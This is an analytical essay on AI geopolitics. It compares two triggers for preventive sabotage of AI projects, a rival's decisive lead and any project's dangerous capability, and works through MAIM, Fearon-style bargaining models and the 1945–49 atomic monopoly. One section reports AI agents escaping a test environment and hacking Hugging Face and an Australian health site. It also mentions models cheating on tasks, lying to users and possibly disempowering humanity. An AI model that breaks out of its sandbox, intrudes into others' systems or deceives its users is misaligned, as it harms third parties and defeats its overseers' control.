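# Relative lead or absolute capability as the threshold for preventive action on AI

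## What the two thresholds measure and where they disagree

Some strategists expect the contest between states over artificial intelligence, above all between the United States and China, to lead to sabotage. They think a state that sees a rival close to superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) will try to damage the rival's project before it is complete, or will threaten to. The state might fear that the rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a position so strong that no other state or group of states could resist it. It might also fear that the rival will lose control of an AI system, which could then act against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot stop and cause damage beyond the rival's borders.

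A state that wants to threaten preventive action must decide what would trigger it. It could act when a rival pulls decisively ahead, or when anyone reaches a dangerous level of capability, regardless of who is ahead and even if the project is its own. In many imaginable situations the two thresholds lead to the same decision, and writers often switch between them without saying so. They lead to opposite decisions when one programme gains a wide lead but both are fairly harmless, and when two rivals reach a dangerous capability together.

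### Prevention, preemption and deterrence

Such action would be preventive rather than preemptive. A state acts preemptively when it believes an attack is imminent and wants to strike first. The usual example is Israel's air assault on Egypt in June 1967. A state acts preventively when the danger is further off and it would rather fight now than later on worse terms. German leaders in 1914 feared that industrial growth would soon make Russia too strong to beat, and that fear helped lead Europe into war. The 2003 invasion of Iraq was also preventive in the older sense of the word, because no Iraqi attack was imminent, although the American and British governments spoke of preemption.

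Preemptive and preventive strikes require a government to know different things. Before a preemptive strike, the enemy's forces already exist, and the hard part is judging whether the enemy means to use them. A preventive strike rests on a forecast of what a rival will be able to do some years from now, and such forecasts are sometimes wrong, as when the Germans overestimated how fast Russia would grow. Under international law, truly preemptive force can count as self-defence, while preventive force usually cannot, so a government that uses preventive force faces worse political consequences. Some cases have features of both. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the threat was still distant, but the Israeli government believed it would soon lose the chance to remove it. AI could also combine a distant danger with a short deadline if the last steps to superintelligence go quickly.

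Most of the proposals concern threats of preventive action, which a state hopes never to carry out. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, explains how such threats work. To deter an action, a state draws a red line and commits itself to respond if the other side crosses it. The other side has to believe that the state has both the means and the will to respond, and has to expect to lose more than it would gain by crossing the line. Deterrence by denial makes the forbidden action likely to fail, as when a state arms a threatened ally. Deterrence by punishment leaves the offender worse off even if the action succeeds, as with economic sanctions. A threat to wreck an AI project is mainly denial, since the offender stands to lose the project itself.

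MIRI also requires that the other side be unable to reach the unwanted result without crossing the red line, and that the deterring state be able to detect a crossing and communicate the line clearly. A threshold for preventive action is a red line in this sense, so these conditions apply whether it is based on relative lead or absolute capability.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The current debate began with mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They predict that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance, so states will threaten to sabotage projects that seem to aim at it. MAIM is the resulting standoff, in which each state holds back from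 a bid for dominance because it expects its rivals to disrupt the attempt. The United States and China are the main parties, each making the threat and facing it. According to the TIME op-ed that announced the paper, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Vladimir Putin has little chance of obtaining the technology first and might therefore respond to an American bid much as Beijing would. The case for sabotage applies whether or not a state can control the superintelligence it builds, since, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains, a state that keeps control can threaten its rivals and one that loses control endangers everyone.

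The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side refrains from attacking because the other could still destroy it in return. But Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, stress that MAIM involves no retaliation. States disrupt a project when they perceive it as an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack, so the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the RAND research organisation, sees this difference from mutual assured destruction as a defect. In his view, nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, and MAIM makes the first strike the instrument of policy.

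Even MAIM's proponents don't use consistent terms. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses "preventive sabotage", the op-ed uses "preemptive sabotage", and Hendrycks and Khoja write of "AI preemption". Judged by timing, all three terms describe prevention, because an unfinished AI system has not been used to attack anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja would probably disagree, because they argue that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war. A government that accepted this argument would see sabotage as much closer to self-defence against an attack in progress.

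The threatened response escalates from covert interference that slows or degrades a project to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on the facilities, and finally to broader hostilities against assets unrelated to AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* sets separate thresholds for covert sabotage, overt sabotage and physical force, with physical force as a last resort. Escalating in steps gives the other side chances to back down and lets the deterring state find out whether milder measures are enough, but it depends on those measures working. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. MIRI adds that the last step differs in kind, because attacks on assets outside AI amount to punishment.

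Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang combine the threat of sabotage with escalation steps that everyone understands, inspections, data centres away from cities and joint off-switches, all meant to keep the threat from being triggered by accident. They also want to keep AI chips from terrorists and rogue states, and they want the United States to go on competing in AI. MAIM is therefore not meant to halt AI in general, and its threshold has to separate ordinary progress from the "destabilizing" projects that would justify sabotage. MIRI complains that the paper never specifies precisely where that line falls.

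### Two rules and four cases

A state could use either of two simple rules to decide when to take preventive action on AI. Under a lead rule, it acts when a rival's AI capability exceeds its own by a set margin, or is about to. This rule measures the gap in capability between the leading state and its nearest rival, regardless of how advanced they are in absolute terms. Under a capability rule, a state acts when any project, including its own, reaches a set level of dangerous capability, regardless of the gap.

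The words "or is about to" matter because a state that waited until the full margin had opened might no longer have the means to interfere, so a workable lead rule has to include some forecast of where the gap is heading. The words "its own included" mean that a government can act under the capability rule by shutting down its own programme, which the lead rule never requires. The lead rule calls for action only by the side that has fallen behind, and the leader has to take into account what that side may try.

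Suppose a single score from 0 to 100 measured how capable each side's best AI was. The lead rule would require action at a gap of 15 points or more, and the capability rule would require it at a score of 80 or more. Four pairs of scores then cover every combination of the two rules' results. In each pair, either one's own side or the rival may be ahead.

| Side ahead | Side behind | Gap | Lead rule (gap of 15 or more) | Capability rule (level of 80 or more) |
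|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 55 | 5 | no action | no action |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | action | no action |
| 85 | 82 | 3 | no action | action |
| 85 | 60 | 25 | action | action |

At 60 and 55 nobody has grounds to act under either rule. At 85 and 60 the weaker state has grounds under both, and its government can go ahead without deciding which rule it believes in. The example in the TIME op-ed is of this sort. China takes a lead over American laboratories and reaches the brink of a superintelligence that can improve itself, and the United States threatens sabotage. Since the lead and the dangerous level arrive together, a reader cannot tell from the example which of them the Americans are responding to. (The rules still part company over the stronger state, which under the capability rule should stop its own project.)

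The rules disagree on the other two pairs. At 60 and 40 the gap is 20 points, so under the lead rule the state at 40 should act. Neither side is near 80, so under the capability rule nobody should. Supporters of the lead rule will worry that 60 against 40 could become 80 against 45, by which time the weaker state might be unable to do anything about it. Supporters of the capability rule will reply that the weaker state is risking a war over systems that are not yet dangerous, and that states have lived with technological gaps before. A government at 60 has no reason to act under either rule, but if states follow the lead rule, it should expect sabotage from the rival at 40, however harmless its own systems are.

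At 85 and 82, the two rules switch positions. The 3-point gap is too small for either side to dominate the other, so under the lead rule both states can leave matters alone. Under the capability rule, both projects are over the threshold, so each government should stop its own and try to stop the other's, regardless of which one is ahead. This looks perverse to supporters of the lead rule, because an attack would upset the balance that protects both sides. Supporters of the capability rule answer that a balance between governments does nothing to restrain an AI system that neither government controls, and that two such projects create two opportunities for losing control.

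The rules also differ on what would end the danger. Suppose the weaker state climbs from 60 to 75, by its own efforts or by theft, while the stronger state stays at 85. The gap has shrunk to 10 points, so the lead rule no longer applies. But the project at 85 is as dangerous as before, and if the weaker state climbs a little further, there will be a second dangerous project.

### What the numbers leave out

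The scale is illustrative, because no agreed measure of this kind exists and it is hard to know how well any state could measure a rival's capability. The cut-offs of 15 and 80 are also arbitrary, but changing them would change which pairs of scores the rules disagree on without removing the disagreement. For example, if the lead rule required a gap of 25 points, it would no longer apply at 60 and 40, but it would apply at 70 and 40, where the capability rule still would not.

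A single score may also hide differences between fields. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that neither side ever faces a comprehensive advance by the other. A state could then be far ahead in cyber operations but behind in biology. One way to avoid this problem is to set the threshold in a single field. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI researchers, gives the example of a red line against training a model that reaches some advanced level of cyber ability. This is a capability rule. A lead rule could also apply to a single field, though a lead in one field gives less reason to fear domination than a lead in all of them.

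Few writers defend either rule in the bare form given here, so comparing them means partly reconstructing the positions from arguments made for other purposes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang come close to the lead rule when they write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". Hendrycks and Khoja, however, draw their red line at fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. A state could reach that point with or without a lead. They don't think a red line must be exact. They note that American generals have said a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and that no rival seems eager to test where that line is. But they concede that a threshold as empty as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would not shape anyone's expectations.

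A blunter version of the capability rule came from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who, as MIRI recalls, called in 2023 for an international moratorium on frontier AI development, with signatories willing to destroy a data centre that broke it. His proposal did not depend on who was ahead. MIRI itself would draw the line well before automated research, for instance at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, because governments could monitor those more easily. Both are inputs to capability, so this is a capability rule by proxy, set early enough to prevent advanced AI from being built at all.

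Mazarr would prefer that neither the United States nor China threaten the other's AI programme, whatever the trigger. He proposes mutual restraint, better intelligence and a society that can withstand AI-driven harm. His plan also includes enough investment in AI to keep the United States from falling decisively behind, so he treats the gap as a reason to invest rather than to attack.

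## The case for acting on a rival's decisive lead

Supporters of the lead rule doubt that a state slipping behind in AI can always solve the problem by investing more, as Mazarr advises. If the rival's lead is growing fast enough, the extra spending may produce results only after the rival can dictate terms and the weaker state can no longer catch up or refuse. They also think the lead itself is the danger. An AI system that designs superb weapons would worry the Chinese government much less if China had one just as good.

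Political scientists worked out most of this argument before anyone applied it to AI. War destroys things that both sides value, so there is nearly always some settlement that would leave both better off than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates this with two players who must divide $100. Either can start a "war" that costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 on average to each player, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon thinks rational governments still fight for two main reasons. The first is that they may hide their strength or resolve and bluff about it. The second, which the lead rule relies on, is that they may face a commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to use its future strength.

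### Why a growing rival cannot buy peace

Suppose the rising state sincerely offers its neighbour generous terms today in return for being left alone. In ten years it will be able to get better terms, and no authority above the two states can hold it to the old ones. The neighbour foresees this and may prefer to fight while its chances are still good. This can happen even if neither government is greedy. In Fearon's account, both understand each other's motives perfectly and agree about who is stronger. The declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once the rival has grown, even if it does not expect an invasion.

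Fearon argues that Germany and Austria-Hungary had reason to fear Russia's growing power before 1914, even if Russian leaders would have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans. A stronger Russia could have pushed hard enough there to endanger Austria-Hungary without causing a war, because Austria would have had to give way, so the promise would not have been credible. Fearon doesn't claim that this fear alone produced the First World War, but he thinks it made Berlin much more willing to risk war. Even Mazarr, who opposes threats against AI projects, grants that fear of subjugation has led great powers into preventive wars.

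### When an attack pays

Fearon turns the argument into a model. Two states divide a stake worth 1 in every period, for an endless run of periods. In each period the rising state demands a share, and the declining state either accepts or goes to war. Whoever wins a war keeps the whole stake from then on. Four numbers decide what the declining state does:

- p₁ is the rising state's chance of winning a war in the first period.
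- p₂ is its higher chance of winning in any later period.
- c is the cost of war to the declining state, in units of one period's stake.
- δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of receiving 1 a period from now. At δ = 0.9, holding the whole stake for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. The general formula is 1/(1 − δ).

The declining state first works out what war would bring it now. It wins with probability 1 − p₁ and pays c either way, so war is worth

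(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c.

Then it considers peace. From the second period on, the rising state will demand as much as it can without making war the better choice for its neighbour, and that comes to a share of p₂ + c(1 − δ) in each period. The term c(1 − δ) is the cost of war spread evenly over all periods. The declining state wants to avoid that cost, so the rising state can charge for it. In the first period the rising state is still weak and wants to prevent an attack, so it may give up the entire stake. It has nothing more to give, and no promise about later shares would bind it. Peace is therefore worth at most

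1 + δ(1 − p₂ − c(1 − δ))/(1 − δ).

The declining state attacks if war is worth more than this. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and cancelling leaves Fearon's condition:

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Suppose δ = 0.9, each side has an even chance of winning now (p₁ = 0.5), and the declining state's losses from war equal two periods' worth of the stake. War now is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 to the declining state. If the rival's chance of winning will rise to 55%, the rival will later demand 75% of the stake. Peace is worth 1 + 9 × 0.25 = 3.25, counting the whole stake in the first period and a quarter of it afterward, so the declining state accepts. If the rival's chance will rise to 60%, it will demand 80%, peace is worth only 2.8, and the declining state attacks. The break-even point is just under 58%.

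The formula has a limit because no state can demand more than the whole stake. If the rival gives up the first period's stake, peace is worth at least 1 to the declining state, however strong the rival becomes. In the example, war is worth 5 − c, so once c reaches 4, no future shift in power can justify an attack. The limit depends heavily on how strong the rival already is, as this table shows for δ = 0.9.

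| Rival's chance of winning now | Attack pays at c = 1 if the chance will exceed | Attack pays at c = 3 if the chance will exceed | Attack never pays if c is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 26% | 7 or more |
| 50% | 57% | 59% | 4 or more |
| 80% | never | never | 1 or more |

### What this implies for a threshold

No absolute level of capability appears anywhere in the condition. Only the two states' chances against each other matter, along with the cost of war and the states' patience. Two rivals with terrifying weapons and steady odds have no preventive motive, and two rivals with crude weapons and fast-changing odds may have a strong one. In this respect the model supports the lead rule over the capability rule, at least where the danger is domination by another state. (A system that no state controls is not a party to the bargaining, so the model doesn't cover loss of control.)

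The model doesn't support a rule that reacts to the present gap. If p₂ equals p₁, the left side of the condition is negative and an attack is never worthwhile, even when the rival would win nine wars out of ten. The existing division of the stake already reflects the rival's strength, and fighting wouldn't improve on it. The case for attacking depends on how much the rival's chance of winning is about to rise. The table also shows why a government that believed in the lead rule would want to act early. When the rival's chance is 20%, even a war with fairly heavy losses can be worth fighting to stop its rise. At 80%, almost any losses outweigh the gain, so a state that waited for the full margin to open would no longer benefit from attacking.

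The speed of the shift matters as well. Suppose again that c = 2 and the rival's chance of winning will rise from 50% to 70%. If this happens within one period, the declining state attacks. If the chance rises to 57%, then 64%, then 70%, the declining state does not attack, because the rising state can compensate it in each period. The rising state leaves it 93% of the stake in the first period, 86% in the second and 70% in the third, then starts taking 90% for itself. A period here is roughly the time two governments need to strike and carry out a new bargain. Under this logic, ten years of steady AI progress would be much less dangerous than a few months of fully automated AI research that led to the same shift in power.

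Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same mechanism lies behind several kinds of conflict, including preemptive attacks and disputes over territory that itself confers military strength. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts in a single period by more than the bargaining surplus, meaning whatever is left of the stake after each side has received what it could secure by fighting. He also changes a feature of Fearon's set-up that makes war look too easy to reach. There the rising state makes all the demands, so it always squeezes its neighbour until war is no worse than peace, and a small further loss tips the balance. In Powell's version the declining state makes the offers, and war destroys a fraction d of everything at stake. If both states are patient, the declining state prefers war when

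Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the rise in the rival's chance of winning. A war that destroys a fifth of the stake then needs a jump of more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half of the stake, Δ would have to exceed 100 points, so war is never worth it.

That seems to rule out preventive war between nuclear powers. But states that threaten an AI project mostly have sabotage in mind, and neither model includes an attack that halts the rival's growth and leaves everything else alone. It is easy to add one to Powell's version. Let the strike cost s, as a fraction of the stake, and let r be the risk that it escalates to full war. If the strike works, the balance of power stays where it is, so the strike pays when

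Δ(1 − d) > s + rd.

If full war would destroy half of the stake, a strike would lose 2% of it, and the risk of escalation is one in ten, the strike is worthwhile when it prevents a shift of more than 14 points. Sabotage can therefore be a rational response to shifts that would never justify a war, which is the best theoretical argument for MAIM's ladder of escalating steps.

The calculation overstates the case for sabotage in some ways. It assumes that the strike stops the shift for good, but if the project recovers within a year, the attacker may have to strike again at the same risk. A government also has little basis for estimating r. And if full war would destroy 90% of the stake, even sabotage stops being worthwhile, because the rising state could not gain much by threatening a war that would ruin it too. Between nuclear powers, the lead rule therefore holds only if AI weakens the threat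 of retaliation, and strategists dispute whether it could.

### Applying the argument to AI

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two causes of war to the race for superintelligence and considers the commitment problem the larger danger. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could solve its side of that problem by convincing its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could easily do so. They find this very difficult in the hardest case, where everyone is certain that only the United States will get this ability.

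One reason, which comes from the models, is that a penalty that looks heavy today may look trivial to a government with overwhelming power. If a president broke a promise to Beijing and the country gained by it, American voters might not mind. Other states usually punish broken promises in later dealings, but after a decisive shift in power they might be unable to. Patell and Guest add that motives can change, a possibility Fearon's model leaves out. Governments and the people in them change, so an adversary could trust the current administration completely and still fear its successor. The prospect of dominance may also make leaders want to use it.

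Patell and Guest think the real situation is easier than this. A foreign government may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on course for one, that it would use one to destroy its rivals, or that any advantage would last. Each doubt shrinks the expected shift in power, so even imperfect reassurance might keep the government from attacking. They criticise Hendrycks and Khoja for asserting that states cannot trust each other with superintelligence and not considering whether the leading state could deliberately build that trust. The criticism is fair, but it weakens the case for preventive action without refuting it. If AI progress removed these doubts, promises would reassure a rival less just when it most needed to believe them.

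The most direct study of the risk is Burdette and Demelash (2025), *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper that RAND issued as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They ask whether the approach of AGI, which they define as AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, could tempt states into war. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his AI newsletter, quotes the four variables in their framework: the character of the expected shift in power, how well the available preventive strategies would work, what those strategies would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

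The first three correspond closely to terms in the models. The fourth covers how hostile the rival is, which is a given in the models. Inevitable conflict need not mean war, because the framework also includes a rival that would make excessive demands once it was strong, which is the bad peace Fearon describes.

After analysing three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. Their framework suggests this is because leaders would have to expect a large shift in power that leaves them exposed to a hostile rival, and believe that force could prevent it without unacceptable losses. Even leaders who expect AI to be transformative would not have enough reason to attack if they thought the attack would fail or provoke heavy retaliation. According to the passage that Import AI quotes, war is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and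 decisive military advantages, especially if they expect these to come fast and to last for whoever gets there first.

The ranking of the scenarios fits the lead rule less well. Burdette and Demelash find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The table above shows one reason. A state that would win most wars today can bear the losses of fighting over a modest shift in power, while a state that is already losing can bear very few losses. The lead rule gives grounds for action only to the state that is behind, but the commitment problem gives a motive to any state whose position is getting worse, including a leader whose rival is catching up. Such a leader may be more dangerous than the state that is behind.

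This case depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a crisis exercise in which participants first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party was launching a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months. Later they learned that an American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government support. Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, although they recommend making the United States harder to hurt. Clark concludes from the work on preventive attack that advisers who persuade governments that AI will change everything may also be making an attack more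 likely.

Delaney argues in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that the size of the lead matters, since a state would not win just by getting there a week early. If Chinese systems stay close behind American ones, he thinks China will probably be safe. He puts the chance at about 70% that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone reached superintelligence. Given that expectation, he estimates a chance of about 60% that China would respond with attacks that set American AI back by half a year or more, and a 60% chance that the United States would then yield. The chance of all three is about 25%.

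Delaney describes the logic without recommending it, and he doesn't vouch for every argument he lists. His figures are personal judgements, and he gives no method for deriving them. One of his reasons for the first claim is that an American AI might escape control and harm China as well, a danger that comes from the AI's capability, whatever the size of the lead. So the 25% is only partly an estimate of how often a lead would provoke sabotage. It is also consistent with the finding that war is unlikely, because cyberattacks that slowed American AI by six months would satisfy his second claim without a war.

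### The American atomic monopoly, 1945–49

States have faced one large and foreseeable shift of this kind. From 1945 the United States alone had atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union was widely expected to build its own eventually. Some Americans and Britons wanted to act before it did. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, argued in early 1946 that the United States should destroy the atomic facilities of any country that began to make the weapons, unless it was a firm and trusted ally. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to press the Soviet Union into accepting international control of atomic energy while only one side had the bomb, even at the risk of war. The Truman administration did neither, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. In 1950 Truman publicly rejected preventive war.

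The calls closely followed the logic of the commitment problem. A Soviet Union with atomic weapons could press harder everywhere, and no Soviet promise made before 1949 could rule that out afterwards. The United States held back partly because it couldn't count on an easy victory, even with a monopoly on atomic weapons. In May 1949 an American military review under the Air Force general Hubert Harmon concluded that the planned atomic offensive would not by itself make the Soviet Union capitulate, and would not seriously impair its army's ability to advance into Western Europe. A threshold based on the gap in AI faces a similar problem, because a wide gap in technology can translate into a much narrower gap in the chance of winning a war.

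Groves and Russell were also arguing for action by the state that was ahead, the scenario that Burdette and Demelash consider more likely. Under the lead rule, the Soviet Union was the state with grounds to act, since a hostile rival held a seemingly decisive advantage in a new weapon. It did not attack the American programme, which it had little means of reaching. It relied on its large army in Europe, stole American secrets and built its own bomb. The United States did not use its four years of monopoly to destroy the Soviet state. Supporters of the lead rule can answer that the monopoly was too weak to be decisive and that superintelligence would be different. But if the monopoly was not decisive, the atomic case gives them little evidence.

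The temptation to wage preventive war continued after the United States lost its nuclear monopoly. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the cost of being ready indefinitely to inflict greater losses on the Soviet Union than it could inflict in return. If that cost became unbearable, he wrote, the country might have to consider whether to "initiate war at the most propitious moment". Powell treats this as a separate mechanism because it needs no shift in power. A state compares the burden of deterring its rival indefinitely with the expected losses from fighting once to remove the threat. A government that had to spend more on AI every year to avoid falling behind could reason in the same way, so even a stable rivalry can produce a preventive motive.

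### A state that is always behind

If the lead rule sets a fixed margin, a state that can never catch up seems to have a permanent right to attack. In the earlier example, a state at 40 facing a rival at 60 would have grounds for sabotage every year, however peacefully the rival behaved. The rule would also let the slower state veto the faster one's progress.

The models offer a partial answer, because a lasting gap gives no reason to attack if it doesn't change the odds. Supporters could drop the fixed margin and tell states to act only when the gap is about to grow so fast that they will soon be unable to resist. The state at 40 would then not be allowed to attack a rival that stayed at 60, but it might still be allowed to attack one on the way from 60 to 90, which is the case the rule is meant for.

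But this version is harder to apply because it relies entirely on a forecast, and it may not restrain the weaker state much in a field that moves as quickly as AI. Every major advance by the leader worsens the odds for a country with no serious programme of its own. Delaney suggests that Russia could have a stronger motive for sabotage than China, because China can still hope to compete. The objection therefore keeps some force, since a state that is far behind and falling further repeatedly has a motive to act, even if it rarely has the strength.

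### More than two powers

The models include only two states. If every state compared itself with the leader, dozens would already have grounds to act against the United States, though most don't want to. Britain is well behind in AI but doesn't plan to sabotage American data centres, because it doesn't expect the United States to coerce it. Groves made the same distinction when he exempted trusted allies. A workable lead rule has to count only the gaps between states that have reason to fear each other, so it needs a judgement about hostility, which no measure of AI capability can provide.

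One reply is to measure only the distance between the leader and its nearest rival. If China stayed close to the United States, neither would have a decisive strategic advantage, and a weaker country could look to one for protection against the other. Russia might then accept being far behind both. It would have less reason to do so if the two leaders made a deal at its expense, and a smaller country might fall under the influence of whichever leader was nearer.

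A strike also changes the relative position of states that took no part in it. If China and the United States damaged each other's projects, a third power could gain without risk. Each state therefore has some reason to leave the sabotage to others, and an attacker has to consider which state it might help into the lead.

The leader may not be a state, since private companies build the most advanced systems in the United States. A rival government is still likely to count a company's lead as a national one, whether or not the company's own government controls it or could use its lead. A gap between two American companies would not interest Beijing, but a gap between an American company and every Chinese one probably would. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted when AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go. AlphaGo was built by DeepMind, a London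 laboratory owned by Google's parent company, and the writers treated the laboratory's abilities as part of American state power.

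## The case for acting on dangerous capability, whoever has it

The lead rule addresses the fear that a stronger government will dictate to a weaker one. Supporters of the capability rule worry more about harm that no government intends. If an AI company in California lost control of a powerful system, the damage could reach Beijing or London as easily as Washington, whether Chinese laboratories were six months behind or had already caught up.

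Mild versions of this happened in 2026. In July the American company OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). In September it emerged that an OpenAI agent had also hacked an Australian health department website and reached files that were not public, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. Australia is a close American ally and is not in the race for superintelligence, and the website's security did not depend on the gap between American and Chinese AI.

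### Why parity does not help

Parity protects states from each other because each government has something to lose. An AI system that escaped its operators would have no cities or citizens to lose, and threatening the government that built it would not bring it back under control.

The likelihood of such an escape is disputed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a report from MIRI's governance team, argues that developers are not on course to prevent it. An AI system's goals come from a training process that adjusts billions of numbers or more, not from code that engineers write line by line, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers how the system will act in unfamiliar conditions. Current models sometimes cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. A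 system with the same faults and far greater abilities might permanently disempower humanity, either to stop people from building a competitor or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

Scher and colleagues do not try to prove this, and they acknowledge that experts differ. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents put the chance lower, but the argument for a capability rule doesn't depend on a majority, because even a small chance of such an outcome may justify drastic precautions.

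AI could also spread the means of mass killing. Scher and colleagues give biological weapons as a possible example of a technology that is fairly cheap to use and very hard to defend against. Governments have mostly deterred each other from using such weapons, but they have little to threaten a small group with if it can hide or doesn't mind dying. Near parity between two states increases the danger if it means that a dangerous model could leak or be stolen from either of two laboratories.

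The capability would also get cheaper to develop over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would take 1/243 as much computation after five years, so a much smaller organisation might be able to develop what only a superpower could afford before. The gap between the two leaders does not show how fast this is happening. The argument is weaker if the worry is about another government holding the weapons, since ordinary deterrence may be enough. AI might also strengthen defences, although there could be a dangerous interval before defenders caught up.

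### The risk from several projects

Suppose each project that builds a dangerous system has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that n projects all avoid one is 0.9ⁿ, so the risk of at least one catastrophe is 10% with one project, 19% with two and 27% with three. If each project's risk is p, the combined risk is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Risk of each project | One project | Two projects | Three projects |
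|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, with independent causes | 10% | 19% | 27% |
| 10%, about half of it from a flaw common to all | 10% | 15% | 19% |
| 10%, all of it from a flaw common to all | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% alone but 15% each in a race, with independent causes | 10% | 28% | 39% |

Independence is a strong assumption. Laboratories use similar methods, hire each other's staff and copy each other's results, so if the standard way of training an AI to behave well fails in one place, it will probably fail elsewhere. In the extreme case every project has the same hidden flaw, and a second project adds nothing to the risk. (It doesn't reduce the risk either, unless one side's AI could help contain the other's.)

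The calculation also assumes that every project runs to completion. If the first state to succeed used its superintelligence to stop all the others, only its own 10% would count. That might be safer for the world, but it would require the kind of dominance that the lead rule is supposed to prevent.

The last row of the table shows how competition might raise the risk. A developer with a rival two weeks behind may feel that it can't spend months on testing, as it could with a long lead. If that pressure raised the risk of each project from 10% to 15%, two rivals at near parity would together be almost three times as dangerous as one unhurried project. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, and 15% is only an illustration.

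The 10% is no better established. Scher and colleagues use the figure, but for the chance that future AI advances of any kind cause human extinction. If three independent projects together produced a 10% risk, each would carry about 3.5%. Scher and colleagues argue that even 10% overall is unacceptable, because governments require strict precautions, in the nuclear industry and elsewhere, against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

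### A ban at a fixed level

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (TIME, 2023), Yudkowsky called for a moratorium that included a cap on the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, to be lowered over the years as training became more efficient. There would be "No exceptions for anyone, including governments and militaries". He wanted governments to fear a breach of the moratorium more than a shooting war, and to stop treating the matter as a contest of national interests.

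Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky was asking readers to fear a hypothetical catastrophe more than the nuclear war his plan might cause. The strength of this objection depends on how likely each disaster is. Yudkowsky thinks that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and on that view a large risk of war is worth running if it prevents superintelligence from being built. The decision is much closer if each AI project has only a 10% chance of causing catastrophe. Destroying one of two independent projects would then lower the total risk from 19% to 10%, and if the attack had a one in ten chance of starting a nuclear war, it would add slightly more risk of war than it removed of AI catastrophe. A government might still choose to attack, since a nuclear war would probably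 leave survivors.

Scher and colleagues turned the same idea into a draft treaty in November 2025. Its central limits are on training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. Governments would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only approved methods. Owners would have to move any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities.

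Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Finding out afterward would be too late for their purposes, because governments would then have to control every use of the finished model as well as the training of new ones. So they propose a limit on training compute, set well below the frontier. They estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its R1 model. People could keep using R1 under the agreement, though nobody would have been allowed to train it.

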